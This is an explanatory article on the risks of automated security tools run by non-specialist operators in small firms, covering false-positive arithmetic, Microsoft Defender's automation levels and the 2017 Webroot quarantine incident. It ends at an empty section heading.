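# Safety failures when non-specialists run autonomous security tools

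## How automated security tools act, and who runs them in a small organisation

Automated security tools look for attacks on an organisation's computers and accounts and act on what they find by deleting files, locking accounts, cutting computers off from the network or installing fixes. Antivirus software, the oldest kind, mainly checks files. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software also records what happens on each endpoint (any computer, server or phone that runs the tool), assesses whether the activity is an attack, and can act on that assessment. Large companies employ specialists to supervise such tools. A small organisation, meaning one with no full-time security staff, leaves them to an operator who usually has another job. That person has to notice and correct the tool's mistakes.

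In an invented example, a firm of 40 people must submit its payroll to the bank by three o'clock on the last Friday of the month. At 9:10 that morning, the accounting program will not open. The security console reports that at 2:14 a.m. the security tool found a threat in the program's main file and quarantined the file, moving it to a place where it cannot run but can be restored. The console shows a severity of "high" and a threat name that no one in the office understands. The office manager, who looks after the security tool along with the phones and printers, can press "Restore". This will let the firm pay its staff if the alarm is false, but if an attacker has tampered with the program's latest update, it will start the attacker's code on the computer that holds the firm's bank details.

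### From detection to remediation

The tool began by collecting data. The accounting program had updated itself overnight, and the disk now held a file that no computer in the firm had run before. Antivirus software reads such a file's contents and properties. An EDR tool also records what the file does when it runs, including which other programs it starts, which files it changes and which internet addresses it contacts.

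The tool then scored what it had collected, using hand-written rules, learned models or both. A security researcher writes each rule as a condition, for instance that a program is suspect if it starts from a Word document and encrypts files. To train a model, engineers supply many files that they already know to be harmful or harmless, and the training procedure adjusts the model until its output separates the two groups. Nobody writes down the model's criteria, so the vendor may be unable to explain briefly why a file scored high.

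Commercial tools combine learned models with expert-written rules. Microsoft describes both in its Defender Antivirus, which also protects customers of its small-firm product, Defender for Business. On the computer itself, lightweight learned models return a verdict within milliseconds, with separate models for file types that attackers often use, such as Office macros and PDFs. A heuristics engine uses rules to identify features that a file shares with known malware (harmful software), and a behaviour monitor applies predetermined rules to a program after it starts. If these components encounter an unknown file, the computer sends a description of it, or the file itself, to Microsoft's servers. Some models there use only the description. A deep neural network examines the full contents while the computer holds the file back, and returns a decision to allow or block it within seconds. Other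 classifiers analyse what the file does in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment. The servers also apply expert-written rules. If a console displays only a threat name, the operator can't tell which of these methods produced the verdict.

Automated security tools have difficulty telling attacks from harmless programs because both use some of the same techniques. In an account of its behaviour-blocking system, Microsoft gives the example of creating a service, a background program that Windows starts automatically. Malware does this to survive a restart, but many clean applications also create services, and an accounting program's updater may well do so.

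The tool blocks a file when its score reaches a threshold set by the vendor, such as 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. As an invented example, a firm's 40 computers together meet 2,000 new harmless files on each of 250 working days, and the tool wrongly blocks one in 100,000. That produces five false alarms a year from 500,000 files. If three malicious files arrive in the same year and the tool catches all of them, five of the eight files it blocks are harmless, even though it passed 99.999% of the harmless files it checked. Raising the threshold to 0.95 would prevent some of the false alarms but might let one of the malicious files through. Better models reduce this trade-off but don't eliminate it. Eight alarms a year are also too few for an office manager to learn to tell the false ones from the real ones.

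The verdict triggers remediation, the action that follows a detection. A fully automated tool acts without anyone's approval, while a semi-automated one needs a person to approve some or all actions. The common actions differ a good deal in what they can break.

| Remediation | What the tool does | What can break if the tool is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine or delete a file | Moves the file to where it cannot run, or erases it | The program that needs the file stops; an erased file returns only from a backup or a fresh installation |
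| Stop a process | Ends a running program | Unsaved work disappears; a database may keep a half-written record |
| Isolate a computer | Cuts its network connections, usually except the one to the security tool | Its user cannot work; if it is a server, nobody who depends on it can |
| Lock an account | Ends its sessions and refuses new sign-ins | A person loses email and files; if software uses the account, backups or bookings may stop |
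| Block an address or sender | Refuses traffic to or from it | A supplier's website or a customer's invoices become unreachable |
| Install a fix | Updates a program to close a weakness | Another program that relied on the old version fails, or the computer does not restart |

The target of an action can matter more than the action itself. Isolating a receptionist's laptop interrupts one person's work for an afternoon, while isolating the server that holds the patient records can close a clinic. Vendors can therefore set approval requirements by action and target. In BizTech's *How Can AI Agents Support Lean Security Teams?* (2026), Ramya Chitrakar, a vice president of engineering at Google Cloud Security, describes an AI agent (a language model that plans and carries out a series of actions with software tools). In Chitrakar's example, the agent may quarantine a standard workstation at 2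 a.m. but might still need a person's authorisation to change a core firewall rule.

Finally, the tool logs the file, the time, the verdict and the action. Chitrakar wants these records in one place so that the morning shift can see why an agent acted. A 40-person firm has no morning shift, so the first person to read the log is the office manager, who also has work such as payroll to do.

The rules and models these tools use change constantly. Vendors send out content updates, which are new detection rules or data for an installed tool, often several times a day and without changing the program itself. Each endpoint normally downloads them automatically. A change to a model on the vendor's servers needs no download and applies to the next suspect file from any customer. Microsoft says its models that screen files before they run also learn from attacks that its behaviour-based system has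 blocked. This speed makes the tools useful against an attack that is an hour old, but it also lets one faulty rule reach every customer within hours, unless the vendor uses a staged rollout, releasing the update to a few machines first and to more only if nothing breaks.

### Errors of the tool, the settings and the operator

If the accounting program was harmless, its quarantine was a false positive, meaning that the tool classified a harmless file, account or action as malicious. A false negative occurs when the tool classifies something malicious as harmless, such as ransomware (malware that encrypts files so that the attacker can demand payment), and allows it to run.

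A misconfiguration is a wrong setting on a tool that otherwise works. For example, someone who wants to stop scans from slowing down one folder might exclude the whole drive by mistake. The tool's rules and models are sound, but they are never applied to any file on that drive. To the office manager this looks the same as a bad model, but the firm has to correct its own setting because a vendor update won't fix it.

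Operators can also make mistakes through automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated output and discount evidence against it. Experimenters have found this bias in both trained professionals and novices. If the accounting company phones to report that security tools are wrongly flagging its new update, but the office manager sees the word "high" and deletes the program anyway, that is an error of commission, or following incorrect automated advice. If the bookkeeper mentions payments to an account nobody recognises, and the office manager lets it go because the console shows no alerts, that is an error of omission, or missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it. In both examples, the office manager had other evidence to consider. An operator who has none and follows a tool that has usually been right may be making the best available choice.

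### Who the operators are

In Britain, an office manager may well be the person responsible for a small firm's cyber security. For the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) surveyed 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025 and asked in each for the person most responsible for cyber security. In firms of 10 to 49 people, that person was most often a general office manager (26%), followed by another kind of senior manager (18%) and the chief executive (14%). In firms of one to nine people, it was the chief executive in 22%, the owner in 16% and someone in an IT role in only 3%. These percentages describe who answered the questions, so they only approximate who is responsible, but according to DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report*, organisations with under 50 employees typically employ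 no cyber security or IT professional.

People in this position often lack the knowledge and preparation to deal with a doubtful alarm. Across all businesses in the DSIT survey, 22% of respondents did not know whether their firm had cyber insurance, and 25% of firms had a formal incident response plan. The UK government's *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2025*, with fieldwork in the second half of 2024, found that 23% of businesses were not confident about detecting and removing malware, and 32% were not confident about dealing with a breach and had not outsourced the job. The figure for deploying autonomous cyber defences was 14%, but it excludes firms that rated the skill as unimportant to them, so the share unable to do it is probably larger.

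Confidence also tends to overstate skill. The National Cybersecurity Alliance's *2026 Small Business Cybersecurity Awareness & Practices Survey* (2026), which polled 1,000 American business leaders in partnership with the federal cyber security agency CISA, found that confidence was at a high, yet over half of the firms could not confirm a clean security record. American surveys often use "small" loosely, and this one covered everything from two-person shops to companies with a thousand employees, according to SecureWorld's *Survey Reveals the Top Cybersecurity Risks, Challenges for SMBs* (2026).

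In small organisations that have a general IT person, that person handles security in whatever time is left after other work. *Bridging Cybersecurity Gaps in Small Business Security Operation Centers* (Sekiteri, 2024) quotes an American association of rural telecommunications carriers, which said its members' small technical and administrative staffs could rarely spare more than a couple of hours a week for security. It said they would stop all other work to deal with an actual attack but had no time for planning or training. The statement dates from the first draft of the US government's cyber security framework, and it describes companies whose business is running networks.

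An outside company may run the tools instead, such as a managed service provider (MSP), which manages the computers of many small organisations, sometimes hundreds. DSIT found that 64% of firms with 10 to 49 staff had an external cyber security provider, as did 44% of those with fewer than ten, up from 39% a year earlier. One small firm's chief executive told the interviewers that the IT provider "has the final say in control". In the UK government's skills survey, 31% of all businesses outsourced at least one aspect of security. Of those, 83% outsourced malware detection and removal, and 82% outsourced incident response. The DSIT survey found that 48% of all businesses had a provider, but the two surveys used different questions and were a year apart, so the difference does not measure growth.

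At such a firm, a technician in another town may well make the decision about the accounting program. The technician knows the tool better than the office manager does and has probably seen the same alarm at other clients that morning, but may not know that it is payroll day. If an MSP applies one policy to all its clients, any mistake in that policy affects every one of them. In interviews for the skills survey, some organisations complained that outside providers did not understand their needs, and a few doubted the security competence of some MSPs. Customers are badly placed to check, and 23% of outsourcing businesses and 40% of outsourcing charities were not confident that they could judge whether a provider gave value for money.

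A managed service provider (MSP) may not watch alerts around the clock. Managed detection and response (MDR) services and security operations centres do that work. MDR is an outside service whose analysts monitor a customer's alerts and respond to them. A security operations centre is a team that does the same in-house or under contract. Only 15% of British businesses used a security operations centre, compared with 39% of public-sector organisations.

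Polls by security vendors, which have services to sell, show a worse situation. MSSP Alert's *SMBs Under Attack and Unprepared; MSSPs, MSPs Can Help* reports a 2025 poll by the security startup Guardz in which 52% of small and medium-sized American firms left key security functions to an untrained employee or the owner, with no outside provider. SecurityBrief US reports from the same poll that the owner personally dealt with alerts and incidents in 33% of cases.

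### How many use automated tools, and why

Estimates of how many firms use automated security tools range from about 10% to 80%, depending on what the pollster counted. DSIT found up-to-date malware protection in 81% of businesses and dedicated security-monitoring tools in 32%. The UK government's skills survey found that 13% of businesses and 36% of public-sector organisations outsourced some form of autonomous cyber defence. *Why SMBs Are Cutting AI Spend—but Doubling Down on Automated Defense* (Sivesind, 2026) reports a March 2026 Tech.co poll in which 19% of small and medium-sized firms automated their security. That share had barely changed, while other uses of automation had fallen.

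The lowest figure comes from the security company CrowdStrike, which polled 291 small businesses in early 2025. BizTech reports that only 11% used security tools that included AI. This is hard to reconcile with the malware-protection figure, because an ordinary antivirus product like Microsoft's contains learned models on every computer it protects. Many respondents probably run such models without knowing it. The 81% figure does not separate firms whose tool acts alone from those whose tool waits for approval.

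Firms buy automated security tools mostly because attacks can come when nobody is at work. A 40-hour working week leaves the office empty for the other 128 hours, about three quarters of the week. Microsoft's *How artificial intelligence stopped an Emotet outbreak* (2018) describes a malware campaign that reached its first target, a customer in North Carolina, at 12:46 a.m. on Saturday, 3 February 2018. Within 30 minutes it had tried to infect more than a thousand others. Microsoft says its machine-learning models blocked every attempt automatically. Microsoft was reporting on its own product, but the timing would matter however well the product performed. An office manager who read the alert at 9 a.m. on Monday would have seen it about 56 hours after the attack began.

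Few small firms can pay someone to monitor their systems overnight. In WatchGuard's *SMBs Hit Cybersecurity Breaking Point*, a security vendor's survey of nearly 1,000 IT and security leaders in 20 countries, 54% said they could not provide continuous monitoring and response. The share may be higher among firms with no IT leader to survey. The basic argument for full automation is that an action needing approval at 2:14 a.m. would otherwise wait until morning.

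It is less clear how much that delay costs a typical firm. In the DSIT survey, 43% of businesses had noticed a breach or attack within the past year, most of them phishing (fraudulent messages), and 1% had experienced ransomware. The median cost of a firm's most disruptive incident was £0, and the 95th percentile was £4,000. A missed payroll could cost a 40-person firm as much. But the survey counts only attacks that firms noticed and were willing to report, and it captures rare, very expensive ones poorly. Some of the low costs also presumably come from firms whose tools stopped the attack in time.

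## Full automation by default in Microsoft Defender for Business

Microsoft has decided that its security tool for small firms will act without asking them first. It sells Defender for Business to firms of up to 300 people for £2.30 per user per month and promises automated responses around the clock. According to Microsoft's 2024 documentation, *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities*, larger organisations using a related product, Defender for Endpoint, could choose from five levels of automation, while Defender for Business came with full automation on every device and no setting to change it. If the 40-person firm with the missing accounting program used this product, its office manager could undo the removal afterwards but could not make the tool wait for approval next time.

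### The five levels

The level determined what happened after an alert. According to Microsoft's description in May 2026, an alert started an automated investigation on the affected computer. The investigation gave each piece of evidence, such as a file or a service, a verdict of "malicious", "suspicious" or "no threats found". It could then quarantine a file, stop a service or remove a scheduled task (an instruction to start a program at a set time). If the same threat was found on another computer, the investigation expanded to include it.

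| Level | What the tool did alone | What waited for approval |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation | Removed whatever it judged malicious | Nothing |
| Semi-automation, approval outside temporary folders | Acted on files in temporary folders | Action on files anywhere else |
| Semi-automation, approval for core folders | Acted on files outside the operating system's folders | Action on files in the operating system's folders |
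| Semi-automation, approval for all folders | Nothing | Action on any file |
| No automated response | Nothing, because no investigation ran | Nothing |

Two of the semi-automated levels use a file's location to roughly estimate the harm of removing it. Removing a Windows system file can stop a computer from starting, whereas temporary folders rarely hold anything a firm needs. An accounting program is normally in neither place. The tool could have removed it at 2:14 a.m. if approval was required only for core folders, but would have waited for the office manager if approval was required everywhere outside temporary folders. Larger customers could also sort their computers into groups and, as Microsoft explained, give each group its own level. A hospital could have let the tool act alone on office laptops and required approval on servers.

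Even the most cautious automation level did not require a person to approve every quarantine. According to Microsoft, both automated investigation and Defender Antivirus could automatically take actions such as quarantining a file, killing a process or disabling a driver. The automation level applied to the investigation, but the antivirus had its own settings, so it could still have quarantined the accounting program before any investigation began.

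Actions that needed approval went into a queue called the Action Center. At the level that required approval for all folders, they expired after seven days, and Microsoft treated expired actions as rejected. An operator on a two-week holiday could therefore reject a correct removal without seeing it. If Microsoft had treated expired actions as approved, unread ones would have run automatically after a week.

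Larger customers' accounts created before 16 August 2020 started with approval required for all folders by default, unless the customer had defined device groups. Later accounts started with full automation. Everywan's *Defender switches off the investigate button* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells managed security services, points out that in an account from 2018 that nobody has touched since, the tool may have spent years proposing removals and letting them expire. Everywan has a commercial interest in this inference, but it follows directly from the two rules.

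In *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint*, Microsoft blogger israelcohen (2021) gave the company's reasons for changing the default. Since introducing the feature, Microsoft had improved detection accuracy and added an option to undo actions. It had also seen thousands of cases in which customers with full automation contained a threat while customers on the old default remained at high risk because approvals took so long. From 16 February 2021, Microsoft also switched existing customers who had opted into preview features to full automation, though they could switch back.

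### The change of September 2026

On 1 July 2026, Microsoft (2026) told Defender for Endpoint customers that automated investigation would stop running as a separate feature. The notice, updated on 28 August, set the change for early September. After that, staff could no longer start investigations manually, and scripts that started them would stop working. Microsoft said that its always-on antivirus already contained the same protective functions and would detect and respond automatically. It presented the change as a way to "lift the onus of protection from customers". To examine a particular computer, customers could run a full antivirus scan.

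Microsoft did not mention Defender for Business in the notice, and that product's customers had no automation level setting to lose. Microsoft was still advertising automated investigation and response as part of the product in September 2026. Larger customers can be less certain about their approval settings. Microsoft did not mention the five levels in the notice, and Everywan found that the documentation still included them and the seven-day rule on 31 August. If response now happens inside an antivirus that acts immediately, there may be few actions left to hold for approval, but Microsoft did not announce that it was abolishing the levels.

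Operators lost one way of finding out what had happened. Microsoft acknowledged that investigations would no longer appear as a distinct type in its records, and that this might affect monitoring and reporting. Everywan argues that a full scan is a poor substitute because it looks for bad files on one disk, while an investigation also followed the same threat to other computers and gave a verdict on each piece of evidence. Microsoft's own earlier description of the feature supports this comparison. The loss might matter to an outside technician working out how far an attack had spread, though not to an office manager who had never pressed the button.

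### The 40% claim

Microsoft's main published evidence for full automation is that customers using it had 40% more "high-confidence malware samples" removed than customers on lower automation levels. In January 2021, israelcohen attributed this figure to data from "the past year", so it describes roughly 2020. Microsoft repeated the figure in 2024 in almost the same words, including the reference to the past year, and gave no new data.

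Microsoft did not assign customers to automation levels at random, so the groups may have differed in size, in how much malware they encountered or in how well they maintained their computers. Microsoft did not report the number of customers or say whether it had adjusted for these differences. The lower levels may also have included "no automated response", under which automated investigations do not run and therefore remove nothing.

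Some of the gap is almost inevitable, because a fully automated tool carries out every removal it proposes, while a semi-automated one carries out only those that somebody approves within the time limit. If the two groups had met equal amounts of malware, the less automated customers would have removed about 71 samples for every 100 removed under full automation, and the other 29 would mostly have been removals that nobody approved. This suggests that people often failed to respond, even in organisations large enough to buy the more configurable product.

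The figure is much weaker evidence on whether full automation is safe. It counts malware removed, not harmless files removed by mistake. It also doesn't measure the harm that the extra removals prevented, which could have been large if the samples were active ransomware, or small if the antivirus had already stopped them from running. Finally, it covers only high-confidence samples, for which acting without approval is easiest to justify.

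### The 99.99% threshold

Defender for Business also includes automatic attack disruption, which cuts off the accounts and computers that an attacker controls during an attack. In a post on its security blog, Microsoft says that this starts only once the tool has "above 99.99% confidence in the presence of a cyberattack". It then halts ransomware in three minutes on average.

Speed is the best argument for the feature. Microsoft says attackers can now encrypt thousands of devices in less than five minutes, and no office manager will read an alert, understand it and approve a response in that time. The post describes an attack on a multinational in early 2024 that targeted about 2,100 user devices and 1,000 servers. Microsoft's tool covered the user devices and kept more than 99% of them from being encrypted in the second wave. Another vendor's product covered the servers, all of which were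 lost. But Microsoft chose the example, and servers and user devices are different targets, so the case is weak evidence about which product was better.

The 99.99% confidence figure is harder to assess because Microsoft gives no method or error count. A program can assign that probability to its conclusions and still be wrong far more often than once in 10,000, so the figure is meaningful only if someone has checked it against outcomes. Microsoft says in its post that it disrupts 35,000 incidents a month. If all of them had passed the threshold and the confidence were accurate, fewer than four a month would be false. If the tool were right 99% of the time, 350 would be false. Microsoft also says that a customer's likelihood of having files encrypted fell by 300%, which is impossible for a probability, so the post's percentages call for some caution.

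Microsoft's confidence figure, even if accurate, covers only whether an attack is present. The tool must also pick the right accounts and computers to cut off. It could correctly detect an attack on a clinic and still wrongly isolate the clinic's one healthy server.

### How often a detection is right

A tool can be highly accurate on harmless files and still be wrong in most of its detections. Suppose a tool checks 20,000 files on a firm's computers, of which 2 are malicious. It detects 99% of malicious files and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. On average it removes 1.98 malicious files (2 × 0.99) and about 20 harmless ones (19,998 × 0.001), so only 9% of its removals are correct. Harmless files so outnumber malicious ones that even a 0.1% error rate accounts for most of the removals. This base-rate effect also made five of the eight alarms false in the earlier example.

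A better detection rate would hardly raise the share of correct removals, which depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate. Even if the tool caught both malicious files every time, that share would still be 9%.

| Harmless files wrongly flagged | False removals | True removals | Share of removals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 1.98 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 1.98 | 50% |
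| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 | 1.98 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 1.98 | 99% |

At one false positive per million, the firm would expect one false removal in every 50 such batches of files. The 99% figure still depends on how much malware the firm encounters. If only one file in a million were malicious, about half the alarms would be false at the same error rate. A firm that blocks most attacks before they reach its computers will therefore see a higher proportion of false alarms than one that doesn't.

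Recent laboratory tests put good products near the bottom of the table. *16 security solutions for Windows 11 clients in companies* (Selinger, 2026) describes a test by the German laboratory AV-TEST in March and April 2026. The testers copied nearly 1.5 million harmless files to computers protected by 16 business products, installed dozens of applications and opened 500 websites. Several products each wrongly flagged one file, and there were no other false alarms. A false-positive rate of 0.1% would have produced about 1,500 false alarms per product. One error in 1.5 million is slightly below one per million, but a count this low leaves the true rate uncertain. Even a product with no errors could still have a rate of about two per million.

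Microsoft's antivirus does well in such tests. The enterprise version received full marks in that AV-TEST round. It again scored 6 out of 6 for usability, the category that covers false alarms, in the July and August test reported in AV-TEST's *The best Windows antivirussoftware for business users* (2026). In a small-business test, SE Labs (2026) rated it 100% accurate on legitimate software and 96% on protection. AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026) compared 20 consumer products and found 3 false alarms for Microsoft, with a range of 2 to 54 and an average of 14 across the test. AV-Comparatives does not give the number of harmless files it used, so the false-alarm rate can't be calculated.

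A small firm could still do worse than these results suggest if it depends on unusual software. In AV-Comparatives' *Business Security Test March-April 2026* (2026), no product raised a false alarm on common business software, but 11 of the 16 raised at least six on uncommon and non-business files. Microsoft was in the best band, with five or fewer, while three products raised between 31 and 65. AV-Comparatives advises organisations that use uncommon programs or write their own to take note of these figures. A dental practice's X-ray viewer or a council's burial register may have so few users that a security vendor has little chance to learn it is harmless.

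AV-Comparatives lets vendors configure their own products for the business test. Microsoft allowed extra time for checks on its servers, had the tool send it all suspicious samples, turned on blocking of unwanted programs and added a browser extension. An office manager may have none of these settings. The tests also deal mainly with files and websites, and provide no false-positive rate for locking accounts or isolating computers, which can do more damage than removing one program.

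### When asking beats acting

A tool that is right 99% of the time will sometimes be wrong about a vital file. A person who has to approve each removal might catch that mistake, but might also block a correct removal. Whether to require approval therefore depends on the approver's accuracy as well as the tool's.

*p* is the probability that a detection is right. *C_F* is the harm from a false removal, *C_M* is the harm from a missed attack, and *D* is the harm from delay when a correct removal waits for approval. The approver stops a false removal with probability *r* and wrongly blocks a correct one with probability *w*.

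If the tool acts at once, it causes a loss only when it is wrong, so the expected cost is (1−*p*)·*C_F*. If it asks, a false removal still goes through whenever the approver fails to stop it, which costs (1−*p*)·(1−*r*)·*C_F* on average. When the detection is right, the firm either suffers the attack because the approver blocked the removal, or pays for the delay. That adds *p*·[*w*·*C_M* + (1−*w*)·*D*]. Asking is cheaper when the total cost of asking is below the cost of acting, which simplifies to:

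(1−*p*)·*r*·*C_F* > *p*·[*w*·*C_M* + (1−*w*)·*D*]

The left side is the damage that the approver prevents, and the right side is the damage that asking causes.

In a hypothetical example, suppose the tool is right 90% of the time (*p* = 0.9) and has selected a file on an important server for removal. A false removal would cost $100,000, a missed attack $50,000 and the delay $1,000. Removing the file immediately has an expected cost of $10,000.

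An expert stops 90% of false removals and 2% of correct ones. The left side is 0.1 × 0.9 × $100,000 = $9,000, and the right side is 0.9 × (0.02 × $50,000 + 0.98 × $1,000) = $1,782. The left side is larger, so the tool should ask.

A novice stops 20% of false removals and also blocks 20% of correct ones, which is no better than chance. The left side falls to $2,000 and the right side rises to 0.9 × (0.2 × $50,000 + 0.8 × $1,000) = $9,720, so the tool should act.

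| Who receives the question | Damage prevented | Damage caused by asking | Total expected cost if the tool asks | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | $9,000 | $1,782 | $2,782 | Ask |
| Novice | $2,000 | $9,720 | $17,720 | Act |
| Nobody, and the action expires as rejected | $10,000 | $45,000 | $45,000 | Act |

The last row applies Microsoft's seven-day rule to a firm where nobody reviews the queue. With no approvals, every false removal is prevented, but so is every correct one (*r* = 1, *w* = 1), and with these figures this is the most expensive result. It is the strongest argument for denying small firms the choice, since a firm that picked approval because it sounded prudent and then never opened the queue would be worse off than with full automation.

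But the novice's result depends heavily on how often the novice wrongly blocks correct removals. With *r* still at 0.2, asking becomes worthwhile if that rate is below about 2.5%. An office manager who approved everything except the removal of programs that the firm had used for years might come close to that rate, catching few mistakes but rarely blocking a correct removal. Someone who rejected removals out of nervousness would do much more harm. A firm might also match the expert's figures by paying an outside analyst to approve actions.

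The cost of a mistake also matters. If a false removal would cost only $2,000, because it affects one laptop and the user can borrow another, even the expert prevents just $180 of damage for $1,782 in added cost. An undo button also reduces *C_F*, provided somebody notices the removal soon. This supports Microsoft's argument that the ability to undo actions made full automation safer. It also supports letting customers treat servers and laptops differently, which larger customers could do but the fixed setting in Defender for Business did not allow.

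The tool's accuracy can outweigh all of this. In the earlier example, a false-positive rate of 0.1% gave *p* = 0.09. With the same $100,000 server, asking even the novice would then prevent about $18,200 of damage and cause about $970. At one false positive per million, *p* is 0.99, and asking even the expert would prevent $900 of damage and cause $1,960. Full automation is therefore a reasonable default for a firm without security staff when Microsoft's tool is handling ordinary files and performs as it does in laboratory tests. The case is weaker for account lockouts, server isolation and rare programs, where *p* is unknown and *C_F* may be high.

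### One faulty rule on every machine

The formula treats detections as independent, but false positives often occur together. Every computer in a firm may run the same accounting program and receive the same content update. If a new rule wrongly matches the program on one computer, it will do so on all of them.

Suppose each of a firm's 40 computers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing the program to a false positive in a given year. The expected loss is 0.04 computers a year, whether or not the errors are independent. If they are independent, the firm will almost never lose the program on more than one computer at a time, and the bookkeeper can run the payroll from another. If one rule causes all the errors, the firm has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of losing the program on all 40 at once. Forty simultaneous failures can cost far more than 40 times as much as one, so the average understates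 the risk. Thousands of other firms with the same rule may also be calling the same vendor or MSP that morning.

Laboratory tests are a poor way to measure this. One rule may decide the tool's verdict on thousands of files, so a test with 1.5 million files does not provide 1.5 million independent trials. A test also samples only the rules in force at the time. AV-Comparatives' *Details of False Alarms* (2026) explains that mistakes on very common files are less likely to appear in a test because vendors usually notice and fix them quickly. Such a mistake can still do a lot of damage before it is fixed, as when Defender deleted legitimate certificates. AV-Comparatives also warns that a rule that fails on a few rare files can later cause a major incident if the vendor does not correct it, so it counts false alarms on obscure programs too.

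Correlated errors weaken two checks that an operator might try. The first is to see whether other computers have raised the same alarm. One bad rule can set off forty alarms that look like a spreading attack, and in that case the alarms after the first add no evidence. The second is to scan the file with a different product, which may make the same mistake. One of Microsoft's three false alarms in the March 2026 test involved a harmless package called Traceorder, and 11 of the other 19 products flagged it too. Some of those products share a detection engine, and AV-Comparatives says it increasingly sees vendors assume that a file must be malware because other vendors detect it.

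Microsoft's automated investigation included one safeguard against mistakes of this kind. If it found the same suspect file or other item on 10 or more further devices, a person had to approve expanding the investigation to them. This required a human decision before an error in the investigation could affect many devices, but the antivirus on each computer could still act independently. Because the threshold was a fixed number of devices, a dental practice with nine computers could lose the same program on all of them without reaching it.

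## Webroot's quarantine of legitimate programs in 2017

On 24 April 2017, the security company Webroot sent out a faulty rule that made its antivirus software quarantine harmless programs on customers' computers. The rule was live for 13 minutes, but some customers were still repairing the damage four days later. Webroot sold its software to households, small firms and managed service providers. Business customers managed it through a cloud console, a website where they could change settings and send commands to all their computers. They could in principle also restore quarantined files from there, but many waited hours for a restore, and some gave up and reinstalled their programs.

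### From the faulty rule to the repair utility

In a notice of 25 April, Webroot (2017) attributed the quarantines to "a rule error that propagated for 13 minutes" starting at 11:52 a.m. Mountain Time on 24 April. Its software had classified good programs as W32.Trojan.Gen, a generic name for a Windows trojan (malware disguised as a legitimate program). It had also blocked Facebook as a phishing site. Metzger (2017) reports in *Webroot false positive blocks Windows files* that a kill switch at Webroot prevented further harm.

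kentko (2017) was one of the first people to report the problem. *W32.Trojan.Gen false positives* includes the log of kentko's 66-second scan, which checked 17,929 files and flagged seven, among them a Canon printing program and several games. kentko uploaded one of the files to VirusTotal, a website that checks a file with many vendors' products, and only Webroot's flagged it. Checking other vendors' results was useful in this case, although vendors sometimes make the same mistake.

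The times below come mostly from Webroot's own notices, including its *Critical Service Announcement* (2017). SiliconANGLE reported the evening post of 24 April.

| Mountain Time | Time since the rule went out | What Webroot did |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April, 11:52 a.m. | – | Sent out the faulty rule |
| 24 April, 12:05 p.m. | 13 minutes | Stopped the rule from spreading |
| 24 April, afternoon | A few hours | Posted steps for restoring files by hand on its support forum |
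| 24 April, 8:40 p.m. | 9 hours | Told forum users that it was still working on the problem |
| 25 April, 12:04 p.m. | 24 hours | Published an announcement on its blog |
| 25 April, 9:41 p.m. | 34 hours | Began trying out a repair utility with volunteer customers |
| 26 April, 10:25 a.m. | 46½ hours | Offered the utility to business customers who opened a support ticket |
| 28 April, 11:44 a.m. | 4 days | Still had about 80 tickets open for the utility |

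Most of the evidence about what happened in between comes from customers' posts on the company's forum, mainly in Webroot's 289-reply thread *W32.Trojan.Gen. False Positive Fix* (2017). Nearly all the posters were anonymous, many were furious, and their loss figures are unverified. But their descriptions of the console agree with one another, and Webroot's staff confirmed some of them in the same thread.

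### Why restoring was harder than quarantining

The faulty rule made computers quarantine files automatically. To restore them through the console, an operator had to find the right site, open the computer's record, select the files and send a restore command. Because the rule caused the same errors on many computers at once, operators everywhere sent these commands on the same afternoon. Webroot admitted in the thread that the console was overloaded and advised customers to restore files on the computers themselves, starting with the most critical.

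Many customers could not restore files directly on the affected computers either. When they opened the quarantine there, a message showed that it was managed from the web console. They first had to use the console to put the computer under an "unmanaged" policy. One customer asked how this could work when the computers were set to check in every 15 minutes but had not responded to the console for over two hours. Webroot later announced that the backlog of commands had cleared, but customers disputed this on its forum. One still had thousands of commands marked "not yet received" after five hours, and on 27 April another could still see unreceived commands from the 24th.

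By the second day, customers had found a way to restore the files that usually worked, and had shared it on Webroot's forum. The operator chose the unmanaged policy in the console, then right-clicked the Webroot icon on the affected computer and refreshed the configuration. The new policy generally arrived in about ten seconds, and the operator could then restore the files. Somebody had to repeat this on every computer, in person or over a remote connection. Some operators had hidden the icon from their staff and could not use this method.

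Restoring the files did not always repair the program. The software had also quarantined entries in the Windows registry, where Windows and other programs keep their settings. One customer found that the console listed only a few of the affected files and none of the registry entries. Another customer wrote on Webroot's forum about a laptop that would not start. Its quarantine held 200 to 300 items, about 95% of them registry entries, and Webroot's support staff said their fixes did not cover registry entries.

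Some files also went back into quarantine after a restart, even when customers had added exclusions for them. One possible reason is that each computer kept a local copy of the old verdicts, since Webroot's staff told customers to run a "reverify" command to clear it. That command went through the same overloaded console. Marking a program as allowed did not restore a copy that was already in quarantine.

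On 25 April Webroot warned customers not to uninstall the antivirus, because doing so would make the quarantined files unrecoverable. Some had already uninstalled it the day before, when that must have looked like the obvious way to prevent more damage, and one reported that a Webroot support agent had suggested it. Bisson's *Webroot causes massive headaches after falsely flagging Windows files as malicious* passed on similar advice for home users, which was to uninstall the product, restore the files from a backup drive and reinstall it. This was sound only for people with a good backup, since the quarantined file might be the only copy.

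Vendors tend to describe whether an action can be undone as a property of the action itself. Microsoft, for instance, tells customers that they can undo most kinds of remediation, except actions taken through Live Response, a feature for working on a computer remotely. For a small firm, it matters more whether its own operator can undo the action in time. The operator has to know what the tool removed, have permission to restore it, get the command through to the computer and end up with a working program. If the office manager with the missing accounting program had pressed "Restore" at 9:10 a.m. and faced the eight-hour backlog that one Webroot customer described, the program would have come back at 5:10 p.m. That was two hours after the payroll deadline, so restoring the program could have prevented only later harm.

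### Instructions that assumed an expert

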